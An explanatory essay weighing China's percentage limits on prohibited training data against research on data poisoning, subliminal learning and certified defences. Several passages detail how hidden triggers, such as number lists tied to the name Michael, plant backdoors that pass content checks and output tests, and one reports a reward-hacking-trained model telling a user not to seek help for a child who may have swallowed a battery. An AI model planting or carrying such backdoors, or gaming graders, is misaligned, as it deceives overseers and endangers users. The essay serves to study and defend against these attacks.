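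Additive predictions can be very accurate for small random deletions. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculated how strongly each training example influenced a model, then added these influences to predict the effect of deleting a random 1% of the data. The predictions correlated with the true results at 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters. But deleting a random 1% leaves about 99% of every kind of data in place, so these results are little evidence of what happens when a developer adds or removes all the examples of one kind.

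The effects of separate pieces of data don't simply add when a model needs several of them together. In one test by Heidari and colleagues, a model had to carry out three operations in a row, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Data that taught one operation were of little use without data that taught the others. An additive model of the data's effects had more than nine times the prediction error of the best model with interactions. The researchers had designed this task to have strong interactions, and the advantage of including them was smaller in more ordinary fine-tuning. In one such task, allowing interactions raised the share of variation explained from 58% to 67%. The researchers note that ordinary text classification need not show such interactions.

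Scattered hints can also combine into knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* and similar work removed documents that teach a dangerous subject, but *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether a model can work out a deleted fact from what remains. Using a city's identity as a harmless stand-in for such a fact, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance or direction between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identified the city, but the model could say that it was Paris and answer questions about its country and food. The researchers call this ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated facts.

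### Ordinary examples that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model easier to manipulate even when no example looks harmful. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples that cause this in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples.

They compared two ways of choosing 20% of the data to remove. In the first, a language model judged the content of each example, using a scoring guide from Maini and colleagues. In the second, the researchers calculated each example's gradient, which describes how training on it would change a model's parameters. They removed the examples whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe answers. They then attacked the trained models by adding specially optimised strings of characters to harmful requests. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

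| Model | All data kept | Worst 20% by content removed | Worst 20% by gradient removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Removing examples by content made almost no difference. This may be partly because Tulu 3 already had little harmful text for the judge to find. The examples that the gradient method removed more often included arithmetic word problems and solutions in which a Python program had crashed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers might reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they stress that they have not shown this.

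These results challenge the assumption that a reviewer can recognise harmful examples by reading them. They are still consistent with harm adding up across examples, because removing the examples that scored worst individually helped.

### Number lists and bird names

Subliminal learning is a more extreme case of harm that a reader can't see. Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs are unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists and ask it to name its favourite animal. The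 student sometimes says cat, although it was never given the instruction to love cats.

A spot check would find none of the 31 Chinese risks in such a list. A person who read every list would not find the trait either, because it lies in small statistical differences between the numbers the two models would choose.

But the effect is fragile. Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student must start from the same parameters. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned open models with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In one experiment, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's lists mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the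 system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when it was empty, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

Another experiment produced a hidden effect without a teacher. *Homeopathic Learning* describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). They used 208 outdated names for real birds. The model then adopted a broad 19th-century persona in conversations unrelated to birds. The effect was much weaker in open models.

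A fact-checker could confirm that each name once referred to a real bird. Unlike the number lists, the bird names have a pattern that a person could notice by reading them together, but not by seeing just one of them in a random sample of a large corpus.

### Poisoned examples that need clean ones

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found cases in which bad data had a harmful effect only after good data were added. If each bad item did harm separately, adding good data should weaken the effect or leave it unchanged.

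The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it continue number lists for users who gave their name as Michael. These lists were the poisoned examples, and "Michael" was the trigger. The clean examples were lists that the same model wrote for other users without the instruction. The researchers kept only correctly formatted lists and threw out numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 13, 88 and 666.

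A student trained on only 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. A student trained on those lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or no name. Poisoned lists made up 4.8% of the larger dataset. If they counted as prohibited content, the first dataset would fail a 5% limit and the second would pass.

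The extra training that came with the larger dataset did not explain the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as were used for the mixture, still gave no German answers. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones gave at most 4.0% German answers.

The researchers then kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poisoned examples, rose to 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and fell to 0% when all were. In a second set of runs, the average at 30% was 36.7% and the peak was at 35%, so the peak's exact height and position are uncertain. But the rise and fall appeared repeatedly, including with Spanish and French.

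They found the same pattern in three settings that did not involve a teacher's number lists:

| Behaviour measured | Poisoned examples alone | With clean examples added | Poisoned share of the mixture | Mixture, tested without the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German answers | 0% | 72.0% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | 2.9% | At most 6.1% |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 20% | 4.5% |
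| Images wrongly classified as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | 4.3% | At most 0.3% |

For the persona, the researchers attached the name Michael to 600 requests answered with archaic bird names, then added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names from the same book that are still in use. The persona rates are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers that it had labelled as 19th-century, all from a second model given the same persona training, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%.

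The misalignment experiment used examples of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a scoring rule instead of doing the task well. For example, one task scored a definition by its proportion of technical terms, and the answer was little more than a list of them. The trigger was a system prompt that told the model its only goal was to pass the grading script. The all-poisoned set and the mixture each had 970 examples, but only 194 of those in the mixture, a fifth, were reward hacking. Even so, the share of misaligned answers more than doubled. In one misaligned answer, the model told a user whose niece might have swallowed a button battery to wait and call nobody.

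In the image experiment, a small network learned to label handwritten digits from 0 to 4 as 7 if they had a white patch in one corner. The researchers then tested it on other digits with the same patch. This network is not a language model, so the effect can't depend on something peculiar to chatbots.

### What the effect depends on

The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers reduced the rate of German answers to 0%, and general instructions had almost no effect on the persona either. The misalignment experiment was a partial exception. One general instruction dataset raised the misalignment rate from 6.7% with poisoned examples alone to 9.7%, while closely matched clean examples raised it to 15.7%. Unrelated data didn't cancel the effect of matched data. When the researchers replaced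 half of the clean lists with general instructions, the rate of German answers fell from 33.6% to either 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers to those instructions.

The German answers also depended on the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example, these answers disappeared in all nine settings they tested, including some where their rate had been above 90%.

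Finally, there had to be enough poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, while 500 produced German answers 18% of the time. This minimum can vary, and seemed to correspond to about one poisoned example per batch. With 500 poisoned lists, adding too many clean ones lowered the rate again. This differs from what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, where the amount of clean data hardly mattered.

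### A regression with two features

A small calculation shows how clean data can have this effect. In the poisoned examples, a request for numbers always comes with the name Michael, so these examples don't show whether the trait goes with the request or the name. The clean examples contain the request without the name or the trait, which suggests that the trait goes with the name.

We can model the student as a regression with two features. The task feature is 1 when the prompt is a request for a number list, and the trigger feature is 1 when the prompt mentions Michael. The trait score is 1 for poisoned examples and 0 for clean ones. The regression predicts this score by adding a weight *u* if the task is present and a weight *v* if the trigger is present.

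Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty, whose strength is λ, represents the tendency of fine-tuning to keep a model close to its starting point. With *n* poisoned examples and no others, the quantity to minimise is

*n*(1 − *u* − *v*)² + λ(*u*² + *v*²)

The two weights play identical roles, so their best values are equal. Setting the slope to zero gives *n*(1 − 2*u*) = λ*u*, and therefore

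*u* = *v* = *n*/(2*n* + λ)

This is just under one half when *n* is large. Now add *m* clean examples. They contribute an error of *mu*², because the regression predicts *u* for each of them and the correct score is 0. Setting both slopes to zero gives

*n*(1 − *u* − *v*) = (*m* + λ)*u*

*n*(1 − *u* − *v*) = λ*v*

The left sides are the same, so *u* = λ*v*/(*m* + λ), which approaches 0 as *m* grows. Putting *u* = 0 into the second equation gives

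*v* = *n*/(*n* + λ)

With 5,000 poisoned examples and λ = 100, both weights start at 0.495. Adding 100,000 clean examples changes *u* to about 0.001 and *v* to about 0.98. The test questions mention Michael but don't ask for numbers, so the answer depends only on *v*, which has almost doubled.

This version explains the direction of the change but not its size. It predicts that the poisoned lists alone would produce about half of the trait, whereas the student showed none of it. Clarke and colleagues therefore use different penalties for the two weights. They assume that a model represents the task much more strongly than a mere name, so it can fit the data with a smaller and less heavily penalised change to the task weight. Their formula is

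*v* = 1/(1 + *c*/*n* + *c*/(*a* + *qm*))

Here *a* is the penalty on the task, *c* is the much larger penalty on the trigger, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The simpler version sets *a* and *c* to λ and *q* to 1. With the constants the researchers chose for illustration, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with *q* = 1, *v* rises from 0.03 to 0.76.

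The formula also gives a peak when the total number of examples is fixed. With perfectly matched clean data, the peak comes when about half the examples are poisoned. A peak at 30% would require a *q* of about 0.18, which seems low for prompts that differ mainly in the user's name. The formula therefore describes the general shape better than it predicts a dangerous percentage. It also can't explain why a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

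Measurements inside Qwen3-8B support the basic idea. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, internal activity shifted slightly towards the pattern for answering in German, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael. In a student trained on the mixture, the shift was about six times as large for prompts that mentioned Michael and almost absent for prompts with other names.

### From fine-tuning experiments to a training corpus

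Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models. They built the poisoned datasets deliberately, and their language models had about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The number lists are probably the least relevant to pretraining, because subliminal learning works only when the student starts from the teacher's parameters, and pretraining normally starts from random ones. The bird names and the images don't require a shared starting point.

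Some results make an effect in pretraining more plausible. Pretraining mostly uses each document once or a few times, and the German effect did not require repetition. After a single pass over 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists, the student answered Michael in German 84% of the time. Clarke and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of Gemma-3-4b-it's parameters, which is evidence against Nief and colleagues' view that subliminal learning is a product of LoRA. But in six of the nine runs, the German answers later disappeared.

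A web-scale corpus would usually already contain clean examples of the same kind. A developer who tested a suspicious source by training a small model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, even though the source might create a backdoor once mixed with the rest of the corpus. An ordinary test of the finished model could also miss the problem. Under a normal system prompt, the model trained on the reward-hacking mixture gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the original model.

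A defender of percentage limits can reply that no content rule was ever meant to catch such data, and that GB/T 45654 has separate requirements for outputs and backdoors. This is a good defence of the limit as a rule about content, but it gives less support to the drafters' claim that training data "directly determine" the safety of a model's outputs, if a rate based on content is supposed to measure that safety.

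The reply also doesn't cover the reward-hacking experiment, because a reader can see that those answers cheat. If a rule classed such examples as prohibited and capped their share at 20%, it would reject the dataset made up entirely of them, which produced 6.7% misaligned answers, and accept the mixture that produced 15.7%.

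## Which numeric rules could support a guarantee

A cap that accepts the more harmful of two datasets can't by itself guarantee anything about the model. These are the steps that would lead from a passed spot check to a safe model, with a verdict on each:

1. *The sample came at random from the data the developer used for training.* An auditor can make this true by fixing the list of files before drawing the sample, but the Chinese standards don't require it.
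2. *The checkers labelled the items correctly.* This is roughly true at best, although an auditor can correct for known error rates.
3. *The share of prohibited content in the corpus is therefore near or below the limit.* Given random sampling and correct labels, this follows by ordinary statistics.
4. *The definition of prohibited content covers everything in the data that could make the model behave badly.* This is false. The Chinese list doesn't cover virology papers, or number lists from a model with a hidden trait.
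5. *A share below the limit does little harm.* This is false for backdoors, which took about 250 documents at every corpus size tested. For toxicity and misinformation, no experiment has found a safe level near 5%.
6. *If harm is small on average, it is small for every user and every subject.* This is false, because a model can be right about nearly everything and wrong about one drug.
7. *Later training and use don't make the model less safe.* This is false too. In Kaplan's experiments, fine-tuning on nothing but correct medical advice made two models much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

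Good auditing can establish the share of prohibited content. The later steps are claims about how models learn and how people use them, and a larger audit sample would not make those claims more certain.

"Safe" also needs a definition. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the processes in the Chinese standard protect citizens and users, but they put the political security of the regime first. A model could do well on political security and still give dangerous medical advice.

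Mathematicians have closely studied one of these steps, the claim that a small share of bad data does little harm. Their results show what else a numeric rule would need to support a guarantee.

### Means and medians

Peter Huber introduced the standard model of contaminated data in 1964. Most of the data come from the distribution of interest, *F*, and a share *π* comes from some other distribution, *Q*, about which the statistician knows nothing:

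data = (1 − *π*)*F* + *πQ*

Suppose someone estimates the typical height in a town from 100 records, five of which are false. The true mean is 170 cm. If each false record gives the height *x*, the mean of all the records is

0.95 × 170 + 0.05*x*

False data can shift the mean by any amount if its share is above zero, because *x* has no limit. Lowering the share to 0.1% doesn't help, since a forger can make *x* 50 times as large.

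The median is the middle record when all of them are sorted by height. Five forged records can move it only a few places up the list, however extreme their heights. If a share *π* of the records is forged, the median can rise no further than the height below which a share 0.5/(1 − *π*) of the true records lies. At 5% contamination, that share is 52.6% instead of 50%. If true heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the median moves by less than half a centimetre. At 40% contamination it can move by almost 7 cm, and at 50% the forger can put it anywhere.

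The same 5% can therefore ruin one estimate and barely affect another. A percentage limit supports a guarantee only when combined with a method that restricts how much each item can influence the result.

Ordinary training is closer to taking a mean. At each step, the program averages the adjustments computed from each example in a batch, although developers usually cap the size of the overall step. They could cap each example's influence instead, but this would also limit what the language model learns from rare examples, which carry much of the useful information in language. Halder and colleagues analysed this trade-off in a simplified mathematical model. A higher cap allows more learning from rare clean examples, but it also gives poisoned examples more influence.

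### The lowest error anyone can promise

Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a limit for learning itself in 1988. In their setting, a learner has to sort inputs into two classes, and each training example has a probability *β* of coming from an adversary who can write anything. They showed that no learner, however clever, can guarantee an error rate below

*β*/(1 − *β*)

At *β* = 5% this is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%.

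An example shows where the formula comes from. A training set has 100,000 examples, of which 95,000 are honest. About 5,000 of the honest ones, or 5.3%, state that a certain drug is safe for children. The adversary uses its 5,000 examples to state that the drug is dangerous, so the learner sees 5,000 statements on each side. It would have seen exactly the same data if the drug were dangerous and the adversary had called it safe, so no method can do better than guessing. A learner that guesses wrong gets every question about the drug wrong, which is an error rate of 5.3% if those questions are as common in use as in the honest data.

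For a model with 5% bad data, the 5.3% error rate is a floor, and most learners do worse against a skilled adversary. Ordinary bad web pages, however, are aimed less precisely at one question than the adversary's examples are.

The result concerns average error, and in the example all of the error falls on one subject. If the drug appeared in only 0.1% of the honest data, the adversary would need only about 0.1% of the training set to make the truth impossible to determine from the data. The model could then be 99.9% accurate overall but wrong every time a parent asks about that drug, so even a proven limit on average error would not guarantee those parents a correct answer.

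### A guarantee by vote

A guarantee for individual answers is possible if the developer changes how the model is trained. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate groups, using a fixed formula that assigns each item based only on the item's own content. It trains a separate model on each group, has all the models answer every question, and takes the most common answer.

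A planted item ends up in one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 for an answer. An attacker has to switch 200 votes to produce a tie, so the answer is certain to survive any 199 planted items. Leaving aside the rule for breaking ties, the number of items that an answer can withstand is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

Altering an existing item counts twice, because it amounts to deleting one item and adding another, which may belong to a different group.

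This works even if nobody recognises the planted items. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger alone doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

The price is accuracy. The formula can never give more than half the number of models, so a stronger guarantee takes more models, and each of them learns from less data. Levine and Feizi tested this on small image collections. The fifth column shows how many planted or deleted images the ensemble could withstand while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly:

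| Task | Training images | Models | Accuracy | Planted or deleted images withstood | Share of the training set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 0.75% |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 0.05% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 0.01% |
| Animals and vehicles | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 0.02% |
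| Animals and vehicles | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 0.01% |

Recognizing digits is so easy that a model trained on only 20 images gets about half of them right. Even for this task, the guarantee covers less than 1% of the training set.

To withstand a planted share of 5%, there would have to be at least twice as many models as planted documents, or at least one model for every ten documents in the corpus. Each model would then learn from about ten documents, regardless of the corpus's size.

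Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) argue in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that no other defence could do fundamentally better. They conjecture that if the best possible learner needs *n* clean examples to answer a question correctly, no defence can withstand more than about *N*/*n* bad examples in a training set of *N*. The intuition is that above that level, a random sample of *n* examples contains more than one bad example on average. They prove the conjecture for several simplified problems. In one, the learner has to memorise *m* unrelated facts, and corrupting about 1/*m* of the training set is enough to defeat any defence on one of the facts.

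This conjecture allows a percentage limit, but the percentage differs from question to question. Wang and colleagues note that a handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8, so they expect the 1 to withstand more poison. Ignoring constant factors, a 5% limit would work only for questions that a learner can get right after about 20 examples.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy makes a similar promise by adding randomness. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 to protect people whose records appear in a dataset. During training, the developer caps how far each example can move the model's parameters, then adds enough random noise to hide any one example's effect. Let *D* and *D*′ be training sets that differ by one item, and let *S* be any outcome, such as the model recommending a certain drug. The method guarantees that

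P(*S* after training on *D*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*S* after training on *D*′)

Here a larger *ε* means weaker protection, and adding more noise makes *ε* smaller. Practical versions also allow a tiny extra probability of failure, which the figures below ignore.

If an attacker plants *k* items, the inequality applies *k* times and the factor becomes e^(*kε*), so the guarantee weakens quickly. Suppose a model trained on clean data would recommend the drug with probability 0.1%, and *ε* is 1. One planted item can raise the probability to at most 0.27%, three to 2%, and five to 15%. With seven, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. With *ε* = 0.01, even 250 planted items can raise the probability to at most 1.2%, but the noise needed for such a small *ε* usually makes a model far less capable.

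### Whether these guarantees work for large language models

Developers have trained language models with differential privacy, but the guarantees are weak against groups of documents. Google used it throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. Its *ε* is 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a model trained on clean data would show some behaviour one time in a million, six planted sequences could raise that to as much as 16%, and for seven there is no guarantee. Real attacks might need many more sequences, since these figures describe the worst case, but the guarantee can't rule out a backdoor from 250 documents.

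Voting is harder to apply to language because a model writes a sequence of tokens instead of choosing one of ten labels. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) offers what it calls the first certified guarantees for generated text, including instruction following and tool use by AI agents. It mainly covers poisoning in the training that follows pretraining. For pretraining, voting that could withstand 250 planted documents would require more than 500 separately trained models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the corpus. No developer appears to have done this for a large model.

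Even a developer with the resources to use voting would need to know how many bad items the corpus contains. In the voting example, the guarantee is that 199 planted items can't change the answer. But if a sample of 4,000 documents from a corpus of a billion contains no planted items, the corpus could still contain about 750,000, so sampling can't show that there are 199 or fewer. The theorem also guarantees only that planted items didn't change the answer, which may have been harmful without them.

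### Other rules for training data

The easiest way to improve the Chinese limits would be to apply them to an upper confidence bound instead of the share measured in the sample. The provider would have to show, with 95% confidence, that the true share is below the limit. For the manual spot check, this would lower the acceptance number from 160 to 139. The change would matter more for the checks on individual sources, which have no minimum sample size. A provider that reads 20 pages of a website and finds nothing wrong has not shown that the rate is below 5%, because a site at 5% would produce such a sample 36% of the time. The provider would have to read at least 59 pages and find nothing wrong, so it would no longer benefit from using a small sample.

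A rule could also set limits by severity, as manufacturers do for defects. This is an illustration, with figures chosen only to show what evidence each rule would need:

| Content | Possible rule | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insults and stereotypes | Upper bound of 4% | No more than 139 bad items in 4,000 |
| Private addresses and medical records | Upper bound of 0.1% | No bad items in about 3,000 |
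| Known child abuse images | None | A match of every file against the lists |
| Planted documents | None found, and a full search after any find | A scan of the whole corpus, plus tests for backdoors |

GB/T 45654 already treats one class this way. In a separate check, the assessor draws at least 4,000 items from all the training data and looks for personal information. Every item that contains it must have the person's consent or another legal basis, so the acceptance number is zero. A single privacy breach in the sample would therefore fail a corpus that could pass the 96% check with a dozen. A clean result would show that fewer than about 0.075% of the items contain personal information without a legal basis, a much tighter bound than the 96% check supports.

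A limit on the number of bad items would not loosen as corpora grow. For this reason, Souly and colleagues argue that researchers should analyse poisoning by the absolute number of examples. They add that attacks get easier as models scale up, because attackers have to hide a similar number of documents in a larger corpus. But their experiments don't supply a safe number, because a regulator would need to know the figure for behaviours that nobody has tested. Verifying a low count would also require scanning the whole corpus.

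Records of origin help a provider trace data after a problem is discovered. Under GB/T 45654, an assessor samples at least 1,000 items from the data a provider collected itself, and each must have a record of when and where the provider obtained it. GB/T 45652, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), also requires providers to keep training batches separate and label them so that the contents remain traceable. If a website turns out to be full of planted text, the provider can find everything that came from it and work out which models used it. The records are no evidence that the text is harmless, because an attacker can post on a respectable site.

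A rule can also require good data instead of limiting bad data. A draft of the annotation standard would have required at least 30% of annotations to be safety annotations, according to Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Tice and colleagues found that 1% of well-chosen text improved a model more than removing 9.3% of the corpus did, which gives some support to requiring good data but not to any particular percentage.

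### What an output test can show

Testing the model's answers avoids most of the uncertain steps between data and behaviour. China's output test requires at least 90% acceptable answers to 1,000 questions, and the statistics are the same as for a spot check. At 900 acceptable answers, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 90% ± 1.9 points. A model with a true rate of 89% passes about 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 88% passes about 3% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%, the provider would need 916 acceptable answers.

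This interval applies only to the bank from which the assessor draws the questions. If the bank has the minimum of 2,000 questions, the assessor draws half of it, and the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points for a model that always answers a question the same way. But the result is then precise only about those 2,000 questions, which the provider wrote and which may be very different from what users ask.

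A model can also have a high overall rate while failing completely on some subjects. The bank must contain at least 20 questions for each of 14 risks, including breach of privacy, defamation and gross inaccuracy. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has exactly 20 for each of nine risks. A model that answered those 180 questions badly and all the others well would score about 91% and would usually pass.

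Whether a model meets the refusal requirement is even less certain, because the assessor may use only 300 questions, which leaves a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way at a 95% refusal rate. Bit Wise adds that the tests use plain questions and don't require anyone to try to trick the model, so a model can pass and still comply when a user rephrases a forbidden request. The tests would also miss a backdoor unless a question happened to contain its trigger.

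In practice, the authorities' requirements go beyond the standard. Before TC260 turned its requirements into a national standard, the internet regulator required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024). Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Bit Wise writes that officials run their own tests before approving a model, so meeting the standard is necessary but not sufficient. A test the provider hasn't seen is better evidence than one it wrote, but outsiders can't judge the quality of the officials' tests unless the authorities publish information about them.

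### The case for percentage limits

The best defence of percentage limits starts with the argument that they need not provide a guarantee. GB/T 45654 describes its purpose, in its introduction, as establishing "safety baselines". A baseline is a minimum, and the limits are used alongside filtering, annotation rules, backdoor checks and output tests.

As one layer, a limit on sources does useful work. No filter catches everything, and what it misses depends on how much bad material goes in. If a source has a contamination rate *π* and the filter has sensitivity *s* and raises no false alarms, the rate after filtering is

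*π*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *πs*)

A filter that catches 80% of prohibited material reduces the prohibited share of a source from 60% to 23%, or from 5% to about 1%. Excluding the worst sources first therefore makes an imperfect filter good enough for ordinary offensive content. Chinese industry analysts call the general idea "safe in, safe out", according to Bit Wise.

The limits also make providers look at their data, because a provider can't record a rate for a website without sampling it. Inspectors can then check the records. Sampling takes little work. At one minute per item, one person can review 4,000 items in 67 hours, less than two working weeks. Certified training, by contrast, would require building hundreds of models or accepting a much weaker one.

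Fixed numbers also give companies certainty. Geopolitechs concluded that the standard's 2024 forerunner might constrain China's AI industry, but that clear requirements would help the industry develop in the long term.

Some evidence suggests that the system as a whole has worked. A Wall Street Journal article, excerpted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, reports that researchers outside China who have reviewed both Chinese and American models often rated the Chinese chatbots safer on certain measures. They said the chatbots produced less violent or pornographic material and encouraged self-harm less often. But Chinese providers also screen questions and answers while a service is running, and nobody has separated the effect of the percentage limits from that of the screening. One reader of Bit Wise's explainer described DeepSeek's chatbot starting to answer a sensitive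 question and then deleting the whole answer. If that is typical, the model had learned the forbidden material and a later filter was hiding it.

### Doubts about enforcement and incentives

The percentage limits are supposed to support the filter, but even a weak filter can meet them. If every source were exactly at the 5% limit, a filter that caught only 21% of the bad items would bring the corpus down to 4%, which is low enough to pass the manual check. The separate duty to remove all prohibited content is much stricter, but the manual check doesn't enforce it.

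A supplier can also meet a percentage limit by adding harmless data instead of removing prohibited data. Suppose the limit is 5% and a package has 1,000 pages, 60 of them prohibited. The supplier can comply by deleting some of the prohibited pages or by adding 200 harmless ones. Adding pages may be easier because the supplier doesn't have to find the prohibited ones, but a model trained on the package would still be trained on all 60.

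Enforcement depends heavily on the companies. Bit Wise reports that under the 2024 draft, providers could hire an outside agency for the assessment, but almost none did. Several Chinese lawyers said the traceability and intellectual property requirements were hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could train on non-compliant data and hide it from regulators. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) reports that China's standards body has often delayed publishing the full texts of standards for months, which makes outside scrutiny harder.

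Other evidence suggests that regulators are strict where they can measure the result. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, says that provincial offices of the internet regulator often demand higher scores than the standard requires. It recommends preparing at least 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and showing a refusal rate of 97% instead of 95%. NetEase has a commercial interest in recommending more work, and one of its companies helped draft GB/T 45654. All these examples concern outputs. Officials can test those themselves, but they need the provider's cooperation to examine a training corpus.

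Alibaba, another of the drafters, has argued for moving the controls in that direction. In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise quotes, the company accepted three red lines for training data: national security, personal information and trade secrets. Beyond those, it asked regulators to avoid "excessive control at the input end" and to rely more on restricting outputs and on remedies after harm occurs. In a white paper that year, it attributed much of the risk to users who deliberately provoke bad answers.

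Lighter control of training data would save Alibaba money, but the experiments give its argument some support, since the share of bad data predicts behaviour poorly and output tests measure behaviour directly. The argument is much weaker for models that anyone can download, including some of Alibaba's own. A provider can screen a chatbot's answers on its own servers, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can switch the screening off, and what the model learned in training remains.
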